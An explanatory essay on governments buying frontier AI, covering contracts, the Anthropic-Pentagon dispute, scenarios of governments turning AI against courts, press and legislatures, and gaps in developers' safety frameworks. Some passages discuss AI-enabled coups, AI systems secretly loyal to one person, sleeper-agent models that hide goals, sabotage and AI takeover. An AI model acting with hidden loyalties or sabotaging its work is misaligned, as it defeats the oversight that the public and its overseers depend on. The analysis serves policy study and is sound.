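# Governments as customers of frontier AI: the risk that safety frameworks leave out

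## How governments buy and run frontier AI

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell mostly to businesses and individuals, but also to governments, and defence ministries and intelligence agencies are among the keenest buyers. Officials use the models for travel forms, policy drafts and logistics. Analysts use them to sort intelligence, and armed forces run them inside larger systems that recommend targets. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court issued the order in Anthropic's suit against the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Both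 sides accepted most of the facts in the order, so it is an unusually good public record of how a developer supplies a military.

### Rules for the developer and rules for the customer

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and which safeguards it then applies. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks usually set thresholds that trigger safeguards. If tests suggest that a new model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, for example, the developer must take certain steps before release, such as guarding the model's files more closely against theft and blocking dangerous requests. All of these duties fall on the developer, and customers do not sign the framework.

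A usage policy is the part of the contract that sets out what customers may not do with the model. According to the court, Anthropic's policy requires users to agree not to use Claude for certain applications that it was not developed for or is not ready for. A customer who violates a usage policy breaches the contract, and the developer can complain, suspend the service or go to court. The policy itself has no technical effect. The technical safeguards make up the safety stack, which consists of the refusals the developer trains into the model, the filters around it, monitoring and human review.

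A developer can also relax its usage policy for one customer, an exception called a carve-out. By January 2026, the policy for Claude's use at the Pentagon had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Safety frameworks and usage policies are easy to confuse, and a buyer or journalist who confuses them will look for protection in the wrong place. A developer can follow its safety framework fully while a customer uses the model for something the framework doesn't cover. The usage policy may forbid that use, but forbidding a use doesn't involve testing whether the model makes it easier.

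### How a model reaches a government

The simplest route is ordinary cloud access, where an agency opens an account, or adds an AI feature to office software it already rents, and gets the same model as any company. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. Still, a public health agency has good reasons to ask about pathogens, while a stranger may not, so such refusals are a fair argument for treating some government customers differently.

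Developers therefore also offer dedicated government versions. Anthropic's is Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users that the Pentagon has accessed through Anthropic's partners' platforms since March 2025. The largest outlet for such versions is GenAI.mil, an unclassified portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 with a special version of Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom ChatGPT for the portal in February 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that this version, ChatGPT Mil, went live on August 31 together with xAI's Grok. Gemini, ChatGPT Mil and Grok are all cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest grade for cloud systems holding sensitive but unclassified data.

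It is harder to say how heavily people use the portal. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release of May 2026, reports 1.3 million users in five months and hundreds of thousands of "agents", meaning models set up to carry out tasks with some independence. But *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes an official's complaint in September that GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents or connect the models to an inbox, and that four hours' work on government systems took twenty minutes with Claude at home. The department may be using the word "agent" loosely.

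In a classified deployment, the model runs on government networks that only people with security clearance can access. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains that the two grades involved are Impact Level 6, which covers secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance.

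How much a developer can see and change once a government is using its model varies from deal to deal. With Claude Gov, a monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the tool cannot intervene. By contrast, OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its models stay in the cloud, that it runs the safety stack itself, and that its employees with security clearances work alongside the users. This is OpenAI's own description of a contract it has published only in part.

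The last route is through an integrator, a contractor that builds a developer's model into a larger government system. The best-known case is the Maven Smart System, a command platform that the US military uses in many targeting operations. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 with Google as its main industry partner. Google withdrew a year later after thousands of its employees protested, and the data analytics company Palantir took over. According to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), Palantir owns the platform, although taxpayers funded its development, and licenses it to the US military and its allies. Maven gathers data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web. Language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others are among the tools that turn the data into recommendations.

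When a government gets a model through an integrator, the developer has less control over how the model is used and knows less about it. Soldiers who use Maven are Palantir's customers, and Palantir can swap one model for another. In Anthropic's case, it was the platform partners who agreed to the usage policy for Pentagon work. The court called that policy a purely contractual limit, which Anthropic could not enforce by technical means, and found that the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren in Iran, he said he did not know.

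### Who holds which rights

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, writes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that contractors routinely restrict what governments do with their products. Public debate about frontier AI sales tends to treat such restrictions as a strange new demand. How far a contractor can restrict use depends on the type of contract and on what the parties negotiate.

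In a commercial purchase, the most common type for AI, the agency buys what the seller already offers to everyone, on the seller's usual terms, including its usage policy. An agency that wants wider rights must ask for them, and the developer may refuse or charge more. An AI feature added to an existing software licence falls under the terms of that licence. Agencies can also order from a catalogue whose terms the General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing body, has already negotiated, and they have little power to change those terms.

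A negotiated contract under Part 15 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation gives a federal agency the most room within the standard rules to write its own conditions on use, data and transparency. But the process is slow and has many procedural requirements, so agencies often avoid it for AI.

Other Transaction agreements fall outside the standard procurement rules. Agencies use them for research, prototypes and some production, and negotiate most of the terms directly with the developer. The form of the contract favours neither side, and the negotiated terms can give the agency broad rights of use or include restrictions sought by the developer.

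| Contract type | Where the terms come from | Position on limits to use |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase | The developer's standard terms | The usage policy applies unless the developer agrees to change it |
| Central catalogue order | Terms agreed in advance by the central purchasing body | The ordering agency can change little |
| Negotiated federal contract | Talks under the standard rules | The agency has wide room to ask for its own terms |
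| Other Transaction agreement | Talks outside the standard rules | Whatever the two sides sign |

A large buyer can push against these starting positions. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract through which it buys AI services. The clause lets the government use a model for anything legal, even if the developer's usage policy prohibits it. Anthropic declined to sign because of concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which bars the supplier from covered government work. Tillipman expects other companies to see this and accept the terms they are offered.

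She also thinks the argument over companies restricting governments obscures a larger failure. A government that buys quickly on commercial terms lacks rights it needs, such as the right to audit a system, learn how it works or switch suppliers. A weak contract can therefore leave the developer unable to hold the government to a limit and the government's own inspectors unable to find out what the system does.

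### The four contracts of July 2025

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The ceiling is the most the government may spend, and actual spending may be lower. CDAO (2025) said the awards were for developing "agentic AI workflows" across a variety of missions. These workflows are chains of tasks that a model carries out with some independence. According to Tillipman, the four awards were Other Transaction agreements.

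The announcement gave few other details. Much of what is known about the contracts' contents comes from The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The outlet sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including logistics, intelligence, warfighting and automated decision-making. Those prototypes became the basis for the tools the Pentagon now runs on classified networks.

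The Pentagon also bought advice under the contracts. All four companies agreed to brief it on how their models performed and where the technology was heading, comment on its plans for adopting AI, and take part in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. In return, they could receive test data for military uses and briefings on missions and threats. The documents describe refining the models in response to military problems, in areas such as intelligence analysis and autonomous systems. This is closer to joint development than to a software subscription, and a developer with such a contract would struggle to claim that it had no idea what the customer wanted the models for.

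One item was "risk forecasting", in which the developers were to predict the dangers their own future models might pose. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that the government should rely on independent assessment. Her concern about incentives is reasonable, though the developers know things about unreleased models that no outsider can know. It is not public whether any of the forecasts dealt with misuse by the Pentagon itself.

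Later amendments expanded the contracts, and the government redacted its descriptions of the additions. An amendment of February 27, 2026 extended OpenAI's contract to classified networks and provided for company engineers to work inside military commands. When The Intercept published its report, the government had not yet released the equivalent documents for the other companies.

### Who supplies the classified networks now

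Anthropic's models were the first from a frontier developer on the US military's classified networks. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies for both Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7. The eight include both developers and firms that mainly sell computing power, and an agreement does not mean that a model is running. Breaking Defense reported that some were still finalising their contracts on the day of the announcement, and the Pentagon gave no dates or prices.

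| Company | On the unclassified GenAI.mil portal | On classified networks |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini, since December 2025 | Agreement announced in May 2026 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Mil, since August 2026 | Contract of February 2026; in use within Maven by September |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Grok, since August 2026 | Agreement announced in May 2026; in use within Maven by September |
| Reflection, a startup that makes open models | Not among the portal's three models | Agreement announced in May 2026 |
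| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Oracle | Not among the portal's three models | Agreements announced in May 2026, chiefly for cloud computing and chips |
| Anthropic | Never added | In use from 2024; Pentagon reportedly stopped by October 2026 |

The entries on Maven rely on statements by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He told reporters in September that the military had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models, and had moved Maven months earlier. He also said Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, so his comparison of the products may be biased.

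A federal appeals court upheld the designation on September 25 (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Ten days later, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (carried in Spanish by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). A Korean summary of the BBC story (정, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 2026) adds that the Pentagon had aimed to finish by the end of August but took longer because Claude was in so many systems. In late October, Toh and Mullins were still not convinced that the military had fully stopped relying on the company. The safest reading is that Anthropic is no longer a supplier, and that outsiders cannot check whether every copy of Claude is gone.

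OpenAI says its February agreement does not cover the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which would need a new agreement. In May 2026, the NSA was reportedly using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, despite the ban. By June, some parts of the agency had lost access to it, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

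### Buyers outside the United States

Other governments use the same routes. NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version of Maven from Palantir for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. A developer whose model is part of an integrator's product may thus serve many governments through a single sale.

In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a master contract with Mistral, a developer based in Paris. The contract gives the armed forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. When a government runs a model on its own hardware, the developer may be unable to shut it off. If the developer has also published the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), the government may not need a contract at all.

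The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that Israel's military reached OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service, and that its use of AI models from both companies had risen steeply after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Microsoft was a general cloud provider with no weapons platform of its own, so its role as intermediary did not indicate what the models were for.

### When the possible misuser is the customer

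Safety frameworks developed around misuse by criminals, terrorists and hostile states that the developer tries to keep from using its model. The developer can refuse them accounts, close the accounts they have, or call the police. But when a lawful government pays for the model, the developer wanted it as a customer, and may have loosened the restrictions on purpose and sent engineers to help. The police work for that government, as do the officials who decide what stays secret and, in the first instance, what counts as lawful. If the developer objects, it stands to lose revenue and perhaps much more.

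A government also has a legitimacy that criminals lack, because voters can remove it, courts can overrule it, and somebody has to defend the country. During his dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. Most of what officials do with these models is probably routine, like the travel forms, and a developer that treated every ministry as a suspect would also do harm.

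These claims depend on domestic checks, namely the courts, legislature, elections, press, opposition and officials who can refuse orders, which together can stop or remove those in power. A model that helps a government do its lawful work might also help it get around these checks. What should a developer test for, refuse, write into the contract and watch for when the customer who might misuse its model is the lawful government?

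## Setting out how a government could turn AI against domestic checks

Developers already write threat scenarios for biological weapons. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that he thinks models without safeguards are getting close to helping someone with a science degree, but no training in biology, through the whole process of making a bioweapon. This scenario has a culprit, an obstacle that has stopped such people until now (a lack of know-how), and a claim about how a model removes it. The developer can then test whether its model supplies the know-how.

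A scenario about a government customer needs the same parts. The culprit is a head of government, a minister or a small circle around one. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) class concentration of power as a "systemic" risk, meaning one that no single actor intends. Naming a culprit matters because a developer that keeps to this classification will never have a user to test against. Ministers already have money, data and experts, so a lack of know-how rarely stops them. Their obstacle is that they need cooperation from other people, some of whom may refuse.

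The scenario also has to explain why nobody stops the abuse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power alone doesn't establish a catastrophe, and that whoever proposes a pathway has to show how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. For a government, those means are the domestic checks.

### The people a ruler needs

A president who wants opponents followed needs officers to follow them, clerks to pull the files and lawyers to sign the paperwork. Any of them can refuse, stall, resign or call a journalist. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists the reasons American officials have for resisting. Their interests differ from the president's, the law protects their jobs if they refuse to break it, a later administration might prosecute them, and they have moral and political commitments.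 The three legal scholars expect an AI system doing the same work to have none of these reasons by default, because its builders will optimise it for obedience.

Leaks would also become rare. O'Keefe and colleagues list the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers, the abuses at Abu Ghraib and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures as scandals that came out only because employees or officers spoke up. Engineers will build government AI to keep secrets, so officials may give it their most controversial work. Government AI could also act before a judge can issue an injunction, so the people it harmed could only sue afterwards.

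DiNapoli (2026) quotes Rozenshtein's claim that the real constraint on presidential power "has always been practical, not constitutional". Much of the argument here depends on that claim, which comes from Rozenshtein's 2025 lecture, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*. He drew on his time as a junior lawyer in the Justice Department, where he learned how hard the federal bureaucracy is to govern. Its millions of employees have a good deal of autonomy because nobody can supervise them all. He thinks AI could apply the president's preferences to each of their decisions.

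O'Keefe and colleagues themselves say that AI has yet to transform how the executive branch works. Rozenshtein's most striking example of replacement is Project Maven, where 20 people with AI do video analysis that once took 2,000. But this is military work that few of the 2,000 would have had reason to refuse. For the civilian agencies, the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* counts 3,611 uses of AI in the federal inventory of April 2026, about half of them deployed or in pilot. Such an inventory counts a chatbot for travel forms the same as a tool that picks people for audit.

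### Surveillance of a whole population

Governments have long been able to collect more than they can read. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 full-time staff to watch some 16 million people and still relied on a huge network of informants. Amodei worries that a powerful model could read everything and produce a list of everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so openly.

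US law puts few limits on agencies buying commercial records about people, such as location histories and purchases. Suppose an agency buys these records on one million people and wants each file checked for signs of political disloyalty. At ten minutes a file, the job would take about 167,000 hours. About 83 analysts, each working 2,000 hours a year, could finish it in one year. At an assumed $100,000 each, they would cost $8.3 million.

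Developers price a model's work in tokens, the word fragments into which a model splits text. At 250 words a minute, a person reads 2,500 words in ten minutes, or roughly 3,300 tokens. If each file takes 4,000 tokens, including instructions, and each short verdict takes another 300, a million files come to 4 billion tokens of input and 300 million of output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a top model on general sale, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The reading would cost $32,000 and the verdicts $12,000, for a total of $44,000. Anthropic charges half price on another model, Mythos 5.1, for work submitted in batches, and the same discount would reduce the total to $22,000.

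Cheaper models cut the cost much further. LLM Reference's *Meta Model API Models* lists Meta's Muse Ember at $0.10 per million input tokens, or $400 to read all the files. Artificial Analysis' *Meta* lists a blended price, averaged across token types, of $0.07 per million, or about $300 for the whole job.

| Who reads the files | One million people | The US population (about 340 million) |
|---|---|---|
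| Analysts at $100,000 a year | $8.3 million | $2.8 billion |
| Claude Fable 5.2, list price | $44,000 | $15 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2, if half price | $22,000 | $7.5 million |
| Muse Ember, blended price | $300 | $100,000 |

These are rough numbers. A model that reasons at length before answering might write 2,000 tokens per file, which would raise the cost of running Fable on a million people's files to $112,000. The data costs extra, and prices on classified networks aren't public. The cheap model would make more mistakes, but if it wrongly flagged one person in a hundred, a single analyst could recheck those 10,000 files in ten months.

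An intelligence agency can find the $8 million needed to have people grade the loyalty of a million citizens. It would have more trouble finding 83 people willing to do that work for a year without any of them revealing it. With a model, the agency might need only half a dozen people, provided the model doesn't refuse. The saving in money starts to matter when the agency wants to grade a whole country or repeat the exercise every month.

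### Selective investigation of opponents

The United States has thousands of criminal statutes and millions of regulations, so prosecutors have always had to choose their cases. Rozenshtein is mainly concerned with AI removing the need to choose. His example is a system that finds every visa overstay and generates an enforcement action for each. Legislators set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would let small offences go, so total enforcement would punish people more than legislators intended.

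A narrower use of the same system looks more dangerous to domestic checks. An official could use it to investigate a few hundred judges, journalists, donors and opposition candidates. It would probably find grounds to charge many of them, and a court hearing any one case might see a valid charge. The abuse lies in the government's choice of whom to investigate, which is hard to prove from a single case. Defendants also cannot easily force the government to investigate its friends, because US courts presume that they cannot review a decision not to enforce the law.

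In September 1972 President Nixon's counsel, John Dean, gave the head of the IRS, Johnnie Walters, a list of hundreds of supporters of Nixon's election opponent and asked for investigations. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in his safe. The White House had to ask Walters because his staff did the audits. A political appointee who could set an AI agent to work on the tax database would not need to ask anyone at the IRS to do them.

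A developer will find it hard to detect a government using its model to look for tax fraud among people chosen for their politics, because an honest fraud unit runs the same searches on the same data. The developer therefore learns little about this danger by testing whether the model can find tax fraud. A better test would be to give the model a list of people who share only their politics, and check whether it detects the pattern and how it responds.

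### Automated police and military force

In *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) are most concerned about the military because soldiers are the people whose refusal rulers fear most. Autonomous weapons, drones and robots that fully replace soldiers could obey one person. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way, so a plotter might need to control only a fraction of such an army.

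Amodei describes this danger as too few "fingers on the button". He doesn't want to ban these weapons, since drones have been key to Ukraine's defence and he expects democracies to need them. He says the drones now in use are not fully autonomous. A company that sells language models would supply only part of such a force, for example its planning, target lists or coordination.

AI could remove much of the check that refusal provides, even if a government keeps all its human police. In Rozenshtein's immigration example, human officers carry out the arrests, but software selects whom they arrest. Each officer sees only one name and one instruction, so an officer who might have refused an order to round up a city's union organisers never receives that order.

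### Capabilities that courts and legislatures lack

A court can overrule a government only if it can find out what the government did and act in time. Rozenshtein borrows law professor Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" for AI that even its designers can't fully explain, used behind official secrecy that keeps judges and legislators from examining it. Rapid technological change also makes it harder to act in time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that when technology accelerates, institutions with fixed schedules in effect slow down. A legislature that meets on the same calendar as before has less time to respond to each new development.

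The executive may also get better models than anyone else. Anton Leicht's *Locked Down* describes how this has begun in the United States. Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity, has the NSA define which models fall under national security authorities. It also lets the government see frontier models before anyone else, with about four weeks to consider a release. Officials have already stopped Anthropic from widening access to one strong model and told OpenAI to delay others. They plan to keep their designations of models classified, and Leicht expects intelligence agencies to argue that only they have the knowledge to oversee AI.

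Leicht calls these moves neither Machiavellian nor malicious, and the security reasons for them are real. A four-week head start is far from a monopoly. Any court or congressional office can buy Claude Fable 5.2 today. But Anthropic's price list marks Mythos 5.1 as limited availability, so some capabilities already go only to selected customers. Even with the same model, a legislature may get less out of it than the executive. O'Keefe and colleagues note that Congress has hundreds of members who rarely act as one, while the executive has a single head and far more tasks to give an AI.

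Private companies also hold some of this power. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a 2026 essay, calls it sensible that Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected partners because of its hacking abilities, but raises the concern that one company now decides who may defend themselves. Plotters would have good reason to pressure or infiltrate such a company. If the pressure comes from a government customer, the developer's control over access does not protect anyone else.

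### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Davidson and colleagues combine these dangers into a single argument about AI that surpasses the best human experts at the skills useful for seizing power, such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and that established democracies are not immune. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) likewise argues that an AI-enabled coup might need only a small group, whereas an ordinary one needs many conspirators.

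The report gives three reasons why the risk would rise. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems openly loyal to them alone. Someone could train AI to be secretly loyal to one person while seeming to serve the public, and that AI could pass the loyalty on to the systems it helps build. And a few people could keep the strongest models to themselves. A head of state could use all three, but secret loyalties are chiefly a danger from inside the developer, because a customer that wants obedience can ask for it in the contract.

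When the authors posted a summary online, readers raised several objections. One was that the remedy could make the problem worse, because leaders who fear a coup may install their own allies in AI companies or seize power before their rivals do. Someone replied that any one plotter's chance of winning is tiny, so most powerful people do better by joining forces to prevent a coup. That is a reasonable argument for people who don't know who will win, but a president who already commands the army's new drones may not find it persuasive.

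Another objection was that a coup might be the lesser evil if rule by a human clique would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control for themselves, and would prevent one. A reply in the same discussion was that an attempted coup also makes an AI takeover easier, because the plotter must trust AI with force while having few humans willing to help monitor it. In their summary, the authors point out that many precautions, such as audits and monitoring, guard against both, though people in the discussion wanted each precaution checked separately.

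A third reader feared outside hackers as much as leaders, since a hacker who impersonates a trusted official would control the same obedient system. The essay on Mythos takes up this concern, describing tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the model carried out multi-stage attacks. It concludes that fewer people are now needed to cause serious disruption. But its most dramatic scenario, hijacking a country's autonomous weapons, is possible only if the country has deployed them widely.

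### How strong the evidence is

The best evidence is about people refusing orders, and it is less comforting than the theory. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out. The troops didn't do so, and within hours the lawmakers voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025.

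Refusals have also failed to stop orders from being carried out. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. Other commanders led theirs in, the army killed hundreds of people at least, and Xu went to prison. In October 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and lost their posts, and the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor. Yet the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon resigned within a year.

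Sometimes hardly any officials refuse to take part in an abuse of power. From 1956 to 1971, FBI agents ran COINTELPRO, a secret programme to spy on and disrupt civil rights groups and other political movements. The public learned of it because burglars stole files from a small FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent them to newspapers. Using AI instead of agents would have removed little resistance, but the files might have been harder to steal if they had not been kept on paper in a small office.

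Where refusal helped, it gave another institution time to act or drew its attention. Korean lawmakers needed a few hours to vote, and Congress and the press needed to see two resignations. A scenario should therefore specify what the delay would have made possible. If the courts are already packed and the newspapers closed, an official's refusal may achieve nothing, so replacing that official with AI changes less.

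States have used AI for repression. In Xinjiang, Chinese police fed data about residents into a platform that picked out people for investigation. According to the China Cables, documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged more than 24,000 people in the south of the region in one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent over 15,000 of them to camps. This shows that a government will let software choose whom to detain on a large scale, but not that software can replace the people who carry out the detentions, since the authorities also hired tens of thousands of extra police.

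Rozenshtein also cites leaked documents on GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose system monitors millions of posts a day and writes personalised replies meant to pass as authentic. He reports that the Chinese government has used it against protest movements in Hong Kong and to influence elections in Taiwan. His American examples are much milder. The FBI uses algorithms to rank thousands of tip-line calls a day, and police search a face-recognition database of more than 60 billion images. He also describes a hypothetical president in 2027 who floods the public with tailored propaganda during a scandal.

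Armies loyal to one person remain conjecture, as do secretly loyal systems in government service, though Davidson and colleagues can support the second scenario with laboratory demonstrations of "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. A developer with limited time should write the surveillance and selective investigation scenarios first. Both require only reading, sorting and drafting, which current models do well, and governments attempted both long before AI.

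### When the government is elected and acts lawfully

Many officials would reject this whole exercise, arguing that an elected government that stays within the law isn't misusing anything. They would say that voters chose the government, courts can correct it, and nobody elected the AI company. They could add that refusal can also do harm, since for years after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, state and local officials across the American South refused to integrate them. The Washington Examiner article starts from the same complaint about bureaucrats, that they are slow, unaccountable and nearly impossible to fire, and says voters agreed. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that reasonable people disagree about how far bureaucratic friction is a proper check. Rozenshtein grants that automated enforcement might be more accurate and consistent than human enforcement.

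The objection is right about most government work, but not as a general rule, because what the law permits depends partly on what was practical when legislators and judges made it. Amodei, for example, thinks it would probably not violate the US Constitution for the government to record everything people say on street corners. Legislators and judges had little reason to address this while nobody could listen to all the recordings. A government could now use a model to transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. Amodei wants new civil liberties legislation, perhaps even a constitutional amendment, to close such gaps.

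Those in power also shape the law. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 national emergencies in force in the United States, and says courts usually defer to presidents who invoke one. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, part of a policy under which an elected government interned about 120,000 people. Governments with large enough majorities can also change the statutes or the judges. Day to day, the executive's own lawyers decide what counts as lawful, and O'Keefe and colleagues list biased legal opinions among the ways a government could approve harmful uses of AI.

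None of this makes the developer a good judge of politics. Amodei, whose company had a commercial stake in the question, includes AI companies in his ranking of threats, below China, the leading democracies and undemocratic countries with large data centres. His rule for democracies is to use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda clearly unacceptable. He asks for scrutiny and guardrails for autonomous weapons and strategic advice, because both have legitimate uses. The general rule would not work as a contract term, because anyone could dispute what counts as resembling an autocracy.

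A developer can ask the narrower question of whether a use would make it harder for voters, courts or the legislature to overrule or remove the people in charge. Helping a tax agency catch more evaders would not, but helping it choose targets from a list of opposition donors would, even if every resulting charge were valid. Davidson and colleagues suggest that leaders consider the rules without knowing who will hold power under them. For an elected government, this means asking whether the governing party would accept its opponents using the same tool after the next election.

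### A scenario on paper

Using those parts, a developer could write the surveillance case like this. An interior ministry has a lawful contract for a model and lawfully buys records on a million residents. Nine months before an election, the minister's office asks for a list of people likely to organise strikes or protests. Six employees with security clearances run the job, which would once have taken eighty analysts a year. The model scores every file and drafts grounds for investigating the top 500 people. Tax inspectors and police receive these cases as ordinary referrals. Judges see separate and mostly valid charges, the legislature sees a classified budget line for data analysis, and reporters hear nothing unless one of the six employees talks.

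The developer can take measurements at each step. It can run the task on invented records to see whether the model does it when the political purpose is explicit and when it is only implied. It can check how good the scores are, since a useless list would be less of a threat (though an unjust government might act on it anyway). Most importantly, it can estimate how many people in the ministry would still have to know about the plan and go along with it, and set a threshold below which that number would be dangerously small. Developers assess biological weapons risk in a similar way, by asking how much expertise a model adds.

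## Checking whether a safety framework covers government customers

Once a developer has a scenario on paper, it can look for it in its own safety framework. Outsiders can do the same, because the large developers publish these documents, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's run to only about twenty pages each. Four questions get a reader through most of one:

- Does selling a model to a government, or altering it for one, trigger an assessment?
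- Do the harms on the framework's list include abuse by a state that is a customer?
- Do the required safeguards apply to the versions that governments receive?
- Must the developer disclose the exceptions it makes?

The definitions and footnotes are a good place to start because they determine what counts as a "severe" harm or a "deployed" model. Searching for "trusted", "exempt" and "redact" also tends to find more than searching for "government".

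A framework with no provision on one of these points is best recorded as "silent" rather than "exempt". An exemption is a decision that someone made and should be able to defend, while silence may only mean that nobody raised the matter. Government abuse is then an unmodeled risk, meaning the framework has no scenario, threshold, test or safeguard for it.

The table applies the questions to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

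| Question | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an assessment? | Reports cover "all publicly deployed models" and some internal ones. Silent on government-only versions. | "Any new or updated deployment" that might cross a threshold. No exception for governments. |
| Is abuse by a state customer a listed harm? | Silent. The list is weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. | Silent. The list is biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. |
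| Do the safeguards apply to government versions? | Trusted users may get "exemptions to classifier guards". Silent on whether governments count as trusted. | "Trust-based Access" can itself serve as a safeguard. Silent on governments. |
| Must the developer disclose exceptions? | It must disclose "the existence of each redaction" in a report. Silent on exceptions for customers. | Results "may be redacted or summarized". Silent on exceptions for customers. |

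### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on what its models could do and how it guards them. The report covers every publicly deployed model. It also covers a model used only inside the company if that model poses much greater risks of sabotage, or of automating AI research, than earlier ones did. Claude Gov fits neither description well because it is available only to governments, and the policy doesn't clearly require a report on such a model. Anthropic may still test Claude Gov just as thoroughly, and if it differs little from the public model, a report on that model also tells readers a good deal about Claude Gov.

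One provision does apply to government deals. It requires the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, to review major contracts for consistency with the policy. A government contract can easily pass this review when the policy has no rule about government customers.

States appear among the dangers, but not as customers who abuse the model. Anthropic expects that AI systems working inside governments might one day sabotage that work, which makes the government the victim. It also recommends that once models can automate AI research, no user should become much more likely to cause a catastrophe, "including those backed by top-tier states". Read literally, this covers a government customer. But it is one of a set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. The accompanying remedies are defences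 against model theft and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions), and a customer for whom Anthropic has already relaxed the restrictions needs neither.

The same recommendations call for controls on a developer's own staff, including the chief executive. Anthropic has therefore acknowledged in writing that its own chief executive might misuse a model, but not that a head of government might.

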